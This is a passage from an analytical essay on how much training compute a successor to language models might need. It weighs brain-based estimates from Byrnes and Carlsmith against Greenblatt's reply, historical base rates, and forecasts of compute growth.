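The reasoning model therefore needs less total compute only until the original model would have spent a third of its training compute answering the same questions. A popular model could pass that point quickly. The comparison may also be impossible. Ho and Berg note that when the estimated gain is very large, the equivalent training run is "a purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text for it.

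### What a fair comparison has to state

A claim that one paradigm needs more or less compute than another should include at least the following:

- the task, the test and the score, and whether both methods actually reached that score
- the versions and dates of the two systems, and how much tuning each had received
- the training data, and whether it was the same for both
- the unit, and whether the researchers counted operations or inferred them from time or price
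- the stages included, with the number of uses if running compute is part of the total
- any compute inherited from elsewhere, such as a teacher model or simulated training data
- the range of compute tested, and how far the result extrapolates beyond it

If the old method never reached the score, the comparison should give its best result and the compute it used, not a ratio.

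## Claims that a future paradigm will need far less compute

Nobody can measure how much compute a method needs before the method exists, so people who expect a future paradigm to need far less usually base their argument on the human brain. Steven Byrnes makes the most far-reaching argument of this kind in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He guesses that a brain-like learning algorithm could be trained from scratch to human level, and run at human speed, on something like one consumer gaming GPU.

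Byrnes also states the claim as 1,000 times less training compute than 2022 language models used. His baseline is OpenAI's GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10^22, only ten times the estimate for the speech recogniser Whisper. He thinks it would do things that language models never will, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He usually says that such a paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody knows.

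If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system, and monitoring large data centres would give governments little control over it.

### The argument from the brain

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, as 100 million repeating units of about six layers each, which begin more or less alike and learn from experience. The cortex can learn language, science and business, so a learning algorithm with these abilities must exist. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and none has led to a simulation with modern practical uses. Byrnes concludes that no one has discovered the algorithm yet.

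He also thinks it is fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can be one of four kinds and so takes two bits to record. That comes to about 750 megabytes for the whole body. Not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people, yet the same brain design let people invent farming, computers and rockets.

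His remaining premise is that the scaling curves of language models don't apply to a very different method. He cites the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues of LSTMs and Transformers, whose curves differ. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from today's models, but a new method's curve could be worse or better. The claim that the new method needs less compute therefore depends on how much computing a brain does.

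### How much computation a brain does

The standard reference is a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. The one he trusts most counts the signals that pass between neurons. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, through connections called synapses, so

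FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. To check this estimate, he scaled up from artificial networks that imitate parts of the visual system, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit.

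Multiplying by 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, gives the compute of a life up to early adulthood.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Compared with GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 times less |
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10^14 | 10^23 | 200 times less |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 times less |
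| High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times more |

Training runs have grown since GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is 500 lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure. If Carlsmith's figure is roughly right, developers passed the compute of a human upbringing several years ago.

Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough with the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create". The minimum could be lower, since a program might do the brain's tasks more efficiently than neurons do. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which is often the harder requirement.

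### Getting down to one gaming GPU

Byrnes had explained his lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He considers 10^14 synapses a much better estimate than 10^15 and one FLOP per spike sufficient, which puts the brain at no more than 10^14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, can perform at most 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gave a 75% chance that an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann could run on a PC with this GPU about three years after it becomes widely known how to build such an AI.

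Training is more demanding. A 20-year upbringing (6.3 × 10^8 seconds) at 10^14 FLOP/s takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. An RTX 4090 running constantly at full speed would need 24 years to do this, but Byrnes suggests that training on a single consumer GPU might take "many months". Letting many copies learn in parallel on a larger cluster would save time but wouldn't reduce the number of operations.

The claim holds only if the algorithm needs far fewer than 10^14 operations per second, and Byrnes believes it does. He expects a program that runs the brain's learning algorithm directly to need perhaps 100 times less compute than one that imitates neurons. He compares this to a laptop multiplying two numbers, which is orders of magnitude faster than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them. The upbringing would then take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which the GPU could do in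 three months at full speed, or seven months at 40% of full speed.

But Byrnes says he is giving the factor of 100 "without justification". The claim that training could be done on one GPU seems to depend on that factor, while the claim of 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4 requires only a factor of three. He actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, for a couple of weeks. At full speed, they would perform about 10^22 FLOP, which is close to the amount implied by the 1,000-fold claim.

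Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, which fits in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the GPU. A reader later reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. In response, Byrnes said in 2024 that he was more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, but he kept his overall probabilities. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, thought training would take about 1,000 GPUs, because of memory rather than compute.

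Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss an important principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of compute, and will make up for it with scale. A system could then match people and still need a data centre.

### Whether evolution counts

An estimate based on one lifetime of learning may leave out most of the compute needed to produce human intelligence. In one view that Byrnes describes, evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, so a newborn is a bit like a model that has already trained on millions of lifetimes. Cotra's biological anchors report included both possibilities, with estimates of about 10^24 FLOP for one lifetime and about 10^41 FLOP for evolution. The evolution estimate adds up the activity of the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, at roughly 10^25 FLOP/s for a billion years.

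Byrnes mostly rejects the idea that evolution did much of the brain's learning. He accepts that it tuned the brain's wiring and the settings of its learning algorithm, but he thinks a small team of programmers could find good enough values by trial and error. The genome's small size supports his view, since a few hundred megabytes can't hold the knowledge from millions of lifetimes.

It doesn't show that the values are easy to find, though, because finding even a short program can take a very long search. 10^41 FLOP is a poor guide to what engineers would need, since unlike evolution they can study existing brains, reason about what went wrong and test a change in days instead of generations. But if they needed 10,000 full attempts at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, development would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times what it took to train GPT-4, even though the final training run would be as small as Byrnes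 says.

Raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute that the engineer's brain uses in a year of work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate, based on language models, that the same ratio for AI is several hundred million. Evolution's head start might explain some of this difference. Carl Shulman has suggested another explanation, that a brain the size of a human's would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans died long before that. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the gap.

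### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. His main objection is that before anyone has the complete and efficient algorithm, someone will have a worse version and will probably get it to work by running it on a very large cluster. He expects such a system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything) on a gaming GPU.

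In his example, a method needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. Using Carlsmith's central figure, the method would need 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4. Even using Byrnes's figure of 6 × 10^22 FLOP for an upbringing, it would need three times the compute of GPT-4. Only a few companies could afford the first working versions.

Greenblatt doesn't think a simple core would make progress fast. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, but getting them to their present level took years of research. He also expects developers to combine the new method with existing ones. For example, they could first use 10^26 FLOP to train a brain-like learner to imitate the best human text, although real brains don't learn this way. This would produce useful systems earlier and make progress more gradual.

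Improving past human level takes compute too. Greenblatt estimated that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from 2 standard deviations above the median human player's skill to 7.5, which is well beyond the best human. For AI in general, he expects slower gains of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or nearly 40,000, times more compute.

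Byrnes replied that imitation would probably hinder a brain-like learner. A language model that sees people say something in a given context becomes more likely to say it there, while a person who doesn't understand a remark asks what it means. He expects that a built-in reflex to repeat the remark would get in the way of understanding it. Greenblatt responded that people do learn by imitation, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data, even if it differs from how the brain learns.

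Byrnes thinks a brain-like system won't do anything impressive until nearly all its parts are in place, so there may be no weak version worth scaling up. He estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. For progress to be slow, some obstacle would have to hold the method back for hundreds of person-years while still leaving it useful, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

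He returned to the question in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He attributes only modest gains to better learning algorithms after the Transformer, so he reads the history of language models as showing that developers quickly get close to a method's limits. He adds that a brain-like method wouldn't depend on slowly improving the training data, and that its small training runs would let researchers test ideas faster. He doesn't consider the analogy with language models strong evidence either way.

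The point about faster testing holds only if training runs are small from the beginning, which Greenblatt disputes. If the first versions need a large cluster, each experiment will be slow and expensive, and it could take years to reach the brain's efficiency. Both men could be right about how much compute the paradigm will eventually need and still disagree about how much the first versions will need.

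### Small networks that solve puzzles

Very small networks have done well on ARC, a set of puzzles by François Chollet, and some people see this as an early sign of an approach that needs less compute. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million parameters and trained on about 1,000 puzzles and no text. It has two connected recurrent networks, a slow one that is supposed to plan and a fast one that works out details. Sapient reported that HRM solved 40% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than some large language models of the time.

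ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, found that HRM scored 32% on its private puzzles. When the foundation replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, the score changed by only about five percentage points, so the hierarchical design that HRM is named for contributed little. An outer loop, which feeds each answer back into the network for correction, mattered much more. HRM had also trained on the example grids of the puzzles it was tested on. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from training, the score on the public test fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of the performance came from fitting those particular puzzles.

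Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea later that year in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and a single two-layer network f. It keeps a draft answer y and some working notes z for each puzzle x. It updates the notes several times and then the answer:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated, then y ← f(y, z).

TRM runs this whole procedure up to 16 times. It solved 45% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

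The model uses more compute than its small size suggests, because it applies the same few parameters repeatedly. Training for ARC-AGI-1 took about three days on four H100s. If each ran at 10% to 40% of its maximum speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the total was 1 to 4 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as it took to train the larger version of BERT on billions of words. This is still about 100,000 times less than GPT-4 used, but the trained model can solve only one kind of puzzle, and new puzzles need new training.

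Language models have since done much better on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% of the private puzzles, at $11.64 per puzzle. HRM and TRM show that a specialised network can get moderate scores on these puzzles with little compute, but not how much compute it would take to reach 90% or to learn as wide a range of things as a language model does.

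### Less data is not always less compute

People often mention other critics of language models alongside Byrnes, but most of these critics make a different claim. Yann LeCun, who led the work on the LeNet digit readers, has told students not to work on language models if they want to build the next generation of AI. He wants systems to learn how the world works from video. His proposed method, JEPA, hides part of an image or video and predicts a summary of the missing part rather than every pixel.

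Meta, where LeCun then worked, used one version for images, I-JEPA (2023), to train a 632-million-parameter network in under 72 hours on 16 GPUs. The company said other methods typically took two to ten times as many GPU-hours. That saving is useful but far smaller than a factor of 1,000.

LeCun's best-known argument implies a need for more data. He calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, or about 10^15 bytes. This was more than fifty times as much data as the text used to train a large language model. A machine that had to process this much video could easily need more compute than a language model, unless it could ignore most of the detail.

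In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system learns new skills given what it already knew and how much experience it got. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to work on program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it has seen. A few examples can be enough, but the search can be enormous. With 100 possible instructions and programs ten instructions long, there are 100^10 = 10^20 candidates. Chollet wants neural networks to guide the search. If a network could narrow each choice to five instructions, fewer than 10 million candidates would remain. The compute required depends largely on how well the network guides the search.

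Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) for "a hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach, centered around cognitive models". He mainly objects that neural networks are unreliable, and he wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is a good example of such a hybrid. It combines a language model with a program that applies rules of deduction, and it solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But we can't infer from its success how much compute a general system of this kind would need.

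New companies have raised large sums to develop alternatives. Flapping Airplanes, which aims to train models on far less data, announced $180 million in funding in January 2026, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, announced about $1 billion in March. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its maximum speed, Flapping Airplanes could buy about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with all its money, six times the compute of GPT-4's training run. AMI Labs could buy more than 7 × 10^26. Both companies will spend much of the money on salaries and other expenses, and they need compute for experiments as well as final runs. Still, these budgets fit Greenblatt's expectation of large early systems better than Byrnes's picture of a small group with a few chips.

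### What language models were not supposed to do

Many of these arguments depend on the assumption that language models will never gain some important ability, which would make a new paradigm necessary. Language models have already passed several of the predicted limits. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered questions about this correctly.

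He later made a more general argument about long answers. If each step has a probability e of going wrong and no mistake can be undone, the chance that n steps are all correct is

P = (1 - e)^n.

With one error per million steps, an answer of 17 million steps would have about one chance in 24 million of being right.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude produced a proof of about that length. It settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. LeCun's formula is correct, but its assumption doesn't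 hold here, because a system that uses Lean can find a faulty step and use more compute to try again.

The result surprised people who follow the field. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considered the objection that someone would already have found a much better paradigm if there were one. He replied with an analogy to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He added that its proof need not be intricate, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight. The hypothesis has since been proved, but the proof is not elegant. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000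 pages. Byrnes's analogy survives in a weaker form, since a valuable idea did stay out of reach for 167 years and a shorter proof may still turn up.

The proof is a bigger problem for his view of what language models can contribute. He expected them to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software or a search engine, and thought that imitating human text naturally limited them to what humans already knew. But Claude helped prove something no human had known how to prove. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise says people still chose the problems and supplied the first strategies in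 that month's run of mathematical results.

Byrnes's test, a company that AI founds and runs without human help, differs from proving theorems and is in some ways harder. A model can use Lean to check a proof quickly, while a business plan may take years to fail. But language models may well help to find the next paradigm, though Byrnes thought such help was unlikely to matter much. They could search through many more candidate algorithms than people can.

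None of this determines how much compute the next paradigm would need. Language models could turn out to be capable of everything Byrnes doubts they can do and still use 1,000 times more compute than necessary, or they could fall short and be replaced by something that needs even more compute than they do.

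## What past changes can say about the next one

Byrnes argues from the brain that the next paradigm will need far less compute. The history of AI seems to support the opposite conclusion:

1. When one method replaced another, the new method's best systems used more compute than the old method's best systems.
2. The next change will resemble the earlier ones.
3. The next method will therefore require more compute than current methods.

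The first statement is true of most changes in speech recognition, language modelling and translation. But the conclusion is about how much compute a method requires, and evidence of how much developers used doesn't establish that.

### Why records rise anyway

The largest training runs show how much compute developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run five years from now would use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

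The record would rise by that factor whether the next method needed a thousandth of the compute to match today's best model or ten times as much. A higher record is therefore weak evidence about how much compute the method needs.

Developers also have reasons to put their savings into larger runs, and Epoch AI gave two in a 2025 newsletter article. First, a better method makes a large run more rewarding, because the same compute produces a better model. Second, as AI services become cheaper and better, customers buy more of them in place of other things, such as human work. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that such savings "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

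No economic law guarantees this. If a result takes 1,000 times fewer operations, total compute falls unless people want more than 1,000 times as many results, or harder ones. Computers in general are a mixed precedent. The price of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. By 2025, that share had fallen to about 0.6%. Epoch AI suggests this was because most people had the computers they wanted. The number of operations almost certainly kept rising, because prices were still falling, but people were reinvesting less of the savings in more computing.

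Epoch AI expects AI to be an exception to this pattern if it can replace human workers. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, so spending on computing would have to grow a hundredfold to match them. This forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and it would apply whether a method needed little compute or a lot.

### Methods that could use more computation

When compute gets cheaper, it can make sense to use more of it in place of experts' time, but only if the method improves with more compute. Many older methods didn't. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalls that around 2011 he wouldn't have been sure what to do with a computer ten times bigger (quoted in Willison 2024). *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, where the winning entry in 2007 combined 107 models. A developer today would probably train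 one larger model, but at the time nobody had a standard way to use much more compute to get a much better model.

The methods that succeeded were therefore partly the ones that could use computation as it became cheaper. This pattern may not last if computation stops getting cheaper or budgets stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending.

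Spending can't grow that fast for long. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If budgets levelled off, developers would have more reason to look for methods that get better results from a fixed amount of compute. The next successful paradigm might then differ from earlier ones, which succeeded while budgets were growing.

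### How much five cases can show

There are also very few cases. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something happened in k of n cases, the estimated chance that it will happen next time is

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule initially treats every possible underlying rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so with no cases it gives a probability of one half. It also assumes that the cases are independent.

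The new method's best systems used more compute than the old method's in five past changes: from hand-written rules to language models, from Gaussian mixtures to deep networks in speech recognition, from counting to neural networks in language modelling, from phrase tables to neural networks in translation, and from recurrent networks to Transformers. Under Laplace's rule of succession, five out of five gives an estimated probability of 6/7 that the next change will also use more compute. Weather forecasting is a counterexample, because the learned model needs far less compute for each forecast than the simulation. Including it makes the record five out of six and lowers the estimate to 3/4.

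| Cases counted | More compute | Estimate for the next change |
|---|---|---|
| Five changes, comparing the best systems | 5 of 5 | 6/7, or 86% |
| The same, with weather forecasting | 5 of 6 | 3/4, or 75% |
| Five changes, with the four deep learning cases merged into one | 2 of 2 | 3/4, or 75% |
| Comparing equal performance, without speech | 3 of 4 | 2/3, or 67% |
| The same, with weather forecasting | 3 of 5 | 4/7, or 57% |

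Merging the deep learning cases is reasonable because they happened within about a decade, on the same kinds of chips, and researchers in each field borrowed from the others. The comparison at equal performance excludes speech because the answer there depends on which shortcuts each system uses. Transformers count against the pattern in that comparison because they needed less compute than recurrent networks for the same result.

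Only the last two rows concern how much compute a method required, and their values are close enough to one half that one more case could change the answer. Anyone who already has a strong reason to expect a particular kind of successor, as Byrnes does, won't learn much from them.

### Yudkowsky and his critics

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that the next change will resemble the earlier ones, arguing that each paradigm uses compute in its own way. His essay is an imaginary dialogue with people who forecast AI from the compute of brains or of evolution, ending with Cotra's report. In 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec published his forecast, a typical chess program did its computing during the game. Few people had reason to expect that developers would one day use millions of times more compute to train a system than to run it once. Someone who extrapolates from today's training runs could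 miss a change just as large.

Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's compute to forecasting it from the brain's electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks the brain's compute is no more informative, because AI will use compute differently than the brain does.

He does expect the compute requirement to fall, because knowledge accumulates and developers look for cheaper methods. He suggests that if people had had an unlimited computer in 1960, the quickest known way to make an intelligent program might have been to imitate evolution, which would have taken about 10^43 operations. Training neural networks by gradual adjustment should take far fewer. Nobody can check the 10^43 figure, so the example illustrates his view more than it supports it.

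One of Yudkowsky's historical arguments has held up well. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky pointed out that at this rate, methods from before the Transformer should have matched GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a 77-fold gain for early Transformers, which supports his argument, though the estimate is an extrapolation. His prediction about language models was much less accurate. He mostly expected the GPT design to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but its successors have gone much further without a change of paradigm.

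Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that the report doesn't assume developers will use deep learning, and that its estimate is a soft upper bound because once somebody can afford to build transformative AI by training a very large network, they can use that method or any cheaper one. A paradigm that needed less compute would therefore only make transformative AI arrive sooner.

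The bound holds only if the large network would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. Karnofsky thought a design not too far from GPT probably would, given decades of further innovation. Progress since then has made his assumption more plausible. But the bound concerns when transformative AI could arrive and does not predict how much compute the next paradigm will need. If language models stalled, their successor could require more compute.

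Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and he suspected that methods had changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress. He said he would take a forecast based on electricity use seriously if AI had systematically improved as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect uses. He thought AI's progress had tracked compute in this way.

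In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman argued instead that compute probably explained more of the progress than human work did, because compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human work applied to AI by only a few. He added that much of the work on methods consists of adapting them to larger computers, and that new methods often do badly on old hardware.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked how this could be right when no amount of compute would let ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with hand-written replies, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that every method has a range in which more compute helps, after which returns diminish steeply. A new method may do only slightly better than an old one within the old one's range, and its main contribution is to keep improving beyond it.

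This fits n-gram models, which stopped gaining much from longer sequences before neural networks replaced them. It fits LSTMs less well, because they were still improving when the Transformer overtook them. Kosoy also asked why performance should depend on compute in the same way across very different methods. The steeper curves for Transformers suggest that it doesn't have to. If a new method's curve were much steeper, any extrapolation from current models would underestimate how much its performance improves with compute.

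### Scaling through a change of paradigm

Scott Alexander takes a view similar to Xu's in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He argues that past paradigms let scaling continue after an older one could no longer use compute efficiently, and that the large laboratories won't risk replacing language models as long as they improve with scale. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume where it had stopped.

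He also estimates how long a new paradigm might take, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures fit a simple version of the law in which the chance of lasting at least s more years is

t/(t + s).

The Transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years. It gives a 25% chance within three years, since the chance of no such advance in that time is 9/(9 + 3) = 3/4. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the formula gives a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. These are rough guesses because each relies on a single past interval.

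His other point about timing is stronger. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up. Large clusters now exist, so a lab could use an enormous amount of compute on a promising new method very soon after finding it.

There is less support for expecting progress to resume at the same pace. The laboratories' proposals may all fail, or the method that works may have a different scaling curve. If Alexander is right, the successor's largest runs will be at least as large as today's, but we still wouldn't know how much compute it would need to match today's models.

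### Where someone would find the next method

The compute needed to discover a method is a separate question. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studies 36 innovations used to train the Llama and DeepSeek families of open language models. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used to train all the models for the original paper and estimates the speed of the hardware.

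Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the test versions, on one machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could repeat those experiments in about three and a half hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some of these needed a lot of hardware to test. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could have developed about half of the 36.

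However, among discoveries that used more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median discovery among these in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP, which few small groups could afford.

These numbers also measure the compute used in published experiments. Barnett notes that researchers could probably have managed with less, but that the published experiments leave out failed attempts and earlier work. Almost all of the innovations refine deep learning, and his count gives a small change the same weight as the Transformer. A new paradigm could be much harder to find than the median innovation, or it could depend more on an idea than on experiments.

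A small group's chances depend on how the new method's advantage changes with scale. If it saves a factor of 1,000 at every scale, even a small experiment would reveal it. But suppose the new method follows the steeper of the two invented curves from the beginning, with an exponent of 0.06 against the old method's 0.05, and the curves cross at 10^22 FLOP. A group limited to 10^18 FLOP would find that the new method needs almost five times as much compute as the old one, and might give up, even though at 10^26 FLOP it would need only a little over a fifth as much.

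Careful researchers could still notice that the gap shrinks as compute grows. In this example, the new method needs ten times more compute at 10^16 FLOP, 4.6 times more at 10^18 and 2.2 times more at 10^20. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raised a similar objection to the idea that discoveries require the largest runs. Josephson replied that what leading laboratories call a small experiment may now use hundreds of H100s.

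Josephson thinks the most important advances have shown little benefit at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which he worked on, found a combined gain of up to 3.5 times from changes that help at any scale. He contrasts this with gains of 10 to 50 times from the Transformer at large scale. His clearest example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving change that brought little benefit in the small models of 2019 but became important in much larger ones.

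The Transformer fits his claim poorly. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was already about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP. One H100 can do that much arithmetic in about a second. The researchers had the benefit of later refinements, but the result suggests that a method that does much better at large scale can still show promise in a tiny experiment.

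Some methods may not work at all below a certain size. Forethought gives the example of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model learns from its successes, so it has to solve some of the problems before training can improve it. A small group could get around this by starting from someone else's pretrained model, but then the method's total compute would include the compute used to pretrain that model.

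Forethought also argues that large laboratories have a growing advantage in finding methods with steep curves. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 in a large run. As runs grow, researchers need less skill to notice such a method. Larger runs don't make it easier to notice a method that reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, so a small group has a better chance of finding one first.

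### What a lower requirement does to dates

Suppose a result requires R operations, the largest feasible run today has C operations, and feasible runs grow by a factor of g each year. The result becomes affordable after

log(R/C)/log(g) years,

or immediately if R is already below C. Reducing R by a factor of 1,000 therefore brings the date forward by up to log(1000)/log(g) years. At fivefold growth, this is about 4.3 years. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold for the growth rate, which means 5.0 to 3.9 years.

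Growth in training compute could easily slow. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Leading laboratories may also be unable to keep increasing their share of the world's AI chips, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

| Assumption | Growth in the largest runs per year | Most that a 1,000-fold saving can bring the date forward |
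|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5-fold | 4.3 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6-fold | 5.4 years |
| Runs grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
| Spending stops growing and only chips improve | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

The same saving equals more years of compute growth when compute grows slowly. The fivefold rate is an average since 2020. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so the first row may already overstate growth.

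The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of maximum speed, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. If that capacity grew fivefold a year, a result that needs 10^31 FLOP with current methods would become feasible in 4.7 years, and a method that needed 1,000 times less compute would shorten the wait to about five months. A result that needs 10^29 FLOP with current methods would become feasible in only 1.9 years, so the new method could bring it forward by at most 1.9 years.

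These dates assume that somebody already knows the method. If nobody does, the result arrives only once someone has found the method and has enough compute to use it. Colossus 2 could perform Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP in about half a minute, although learning has to happen partly in order and wouldn't divide neatly among so many chips. Greenblatt expects the first working version to be far less efficient, but even the 10^27 FLOP in his example would take the same cluster less than three weeks. If either of them is roughly right about the compute needed, the date depends on when someone finds the method.
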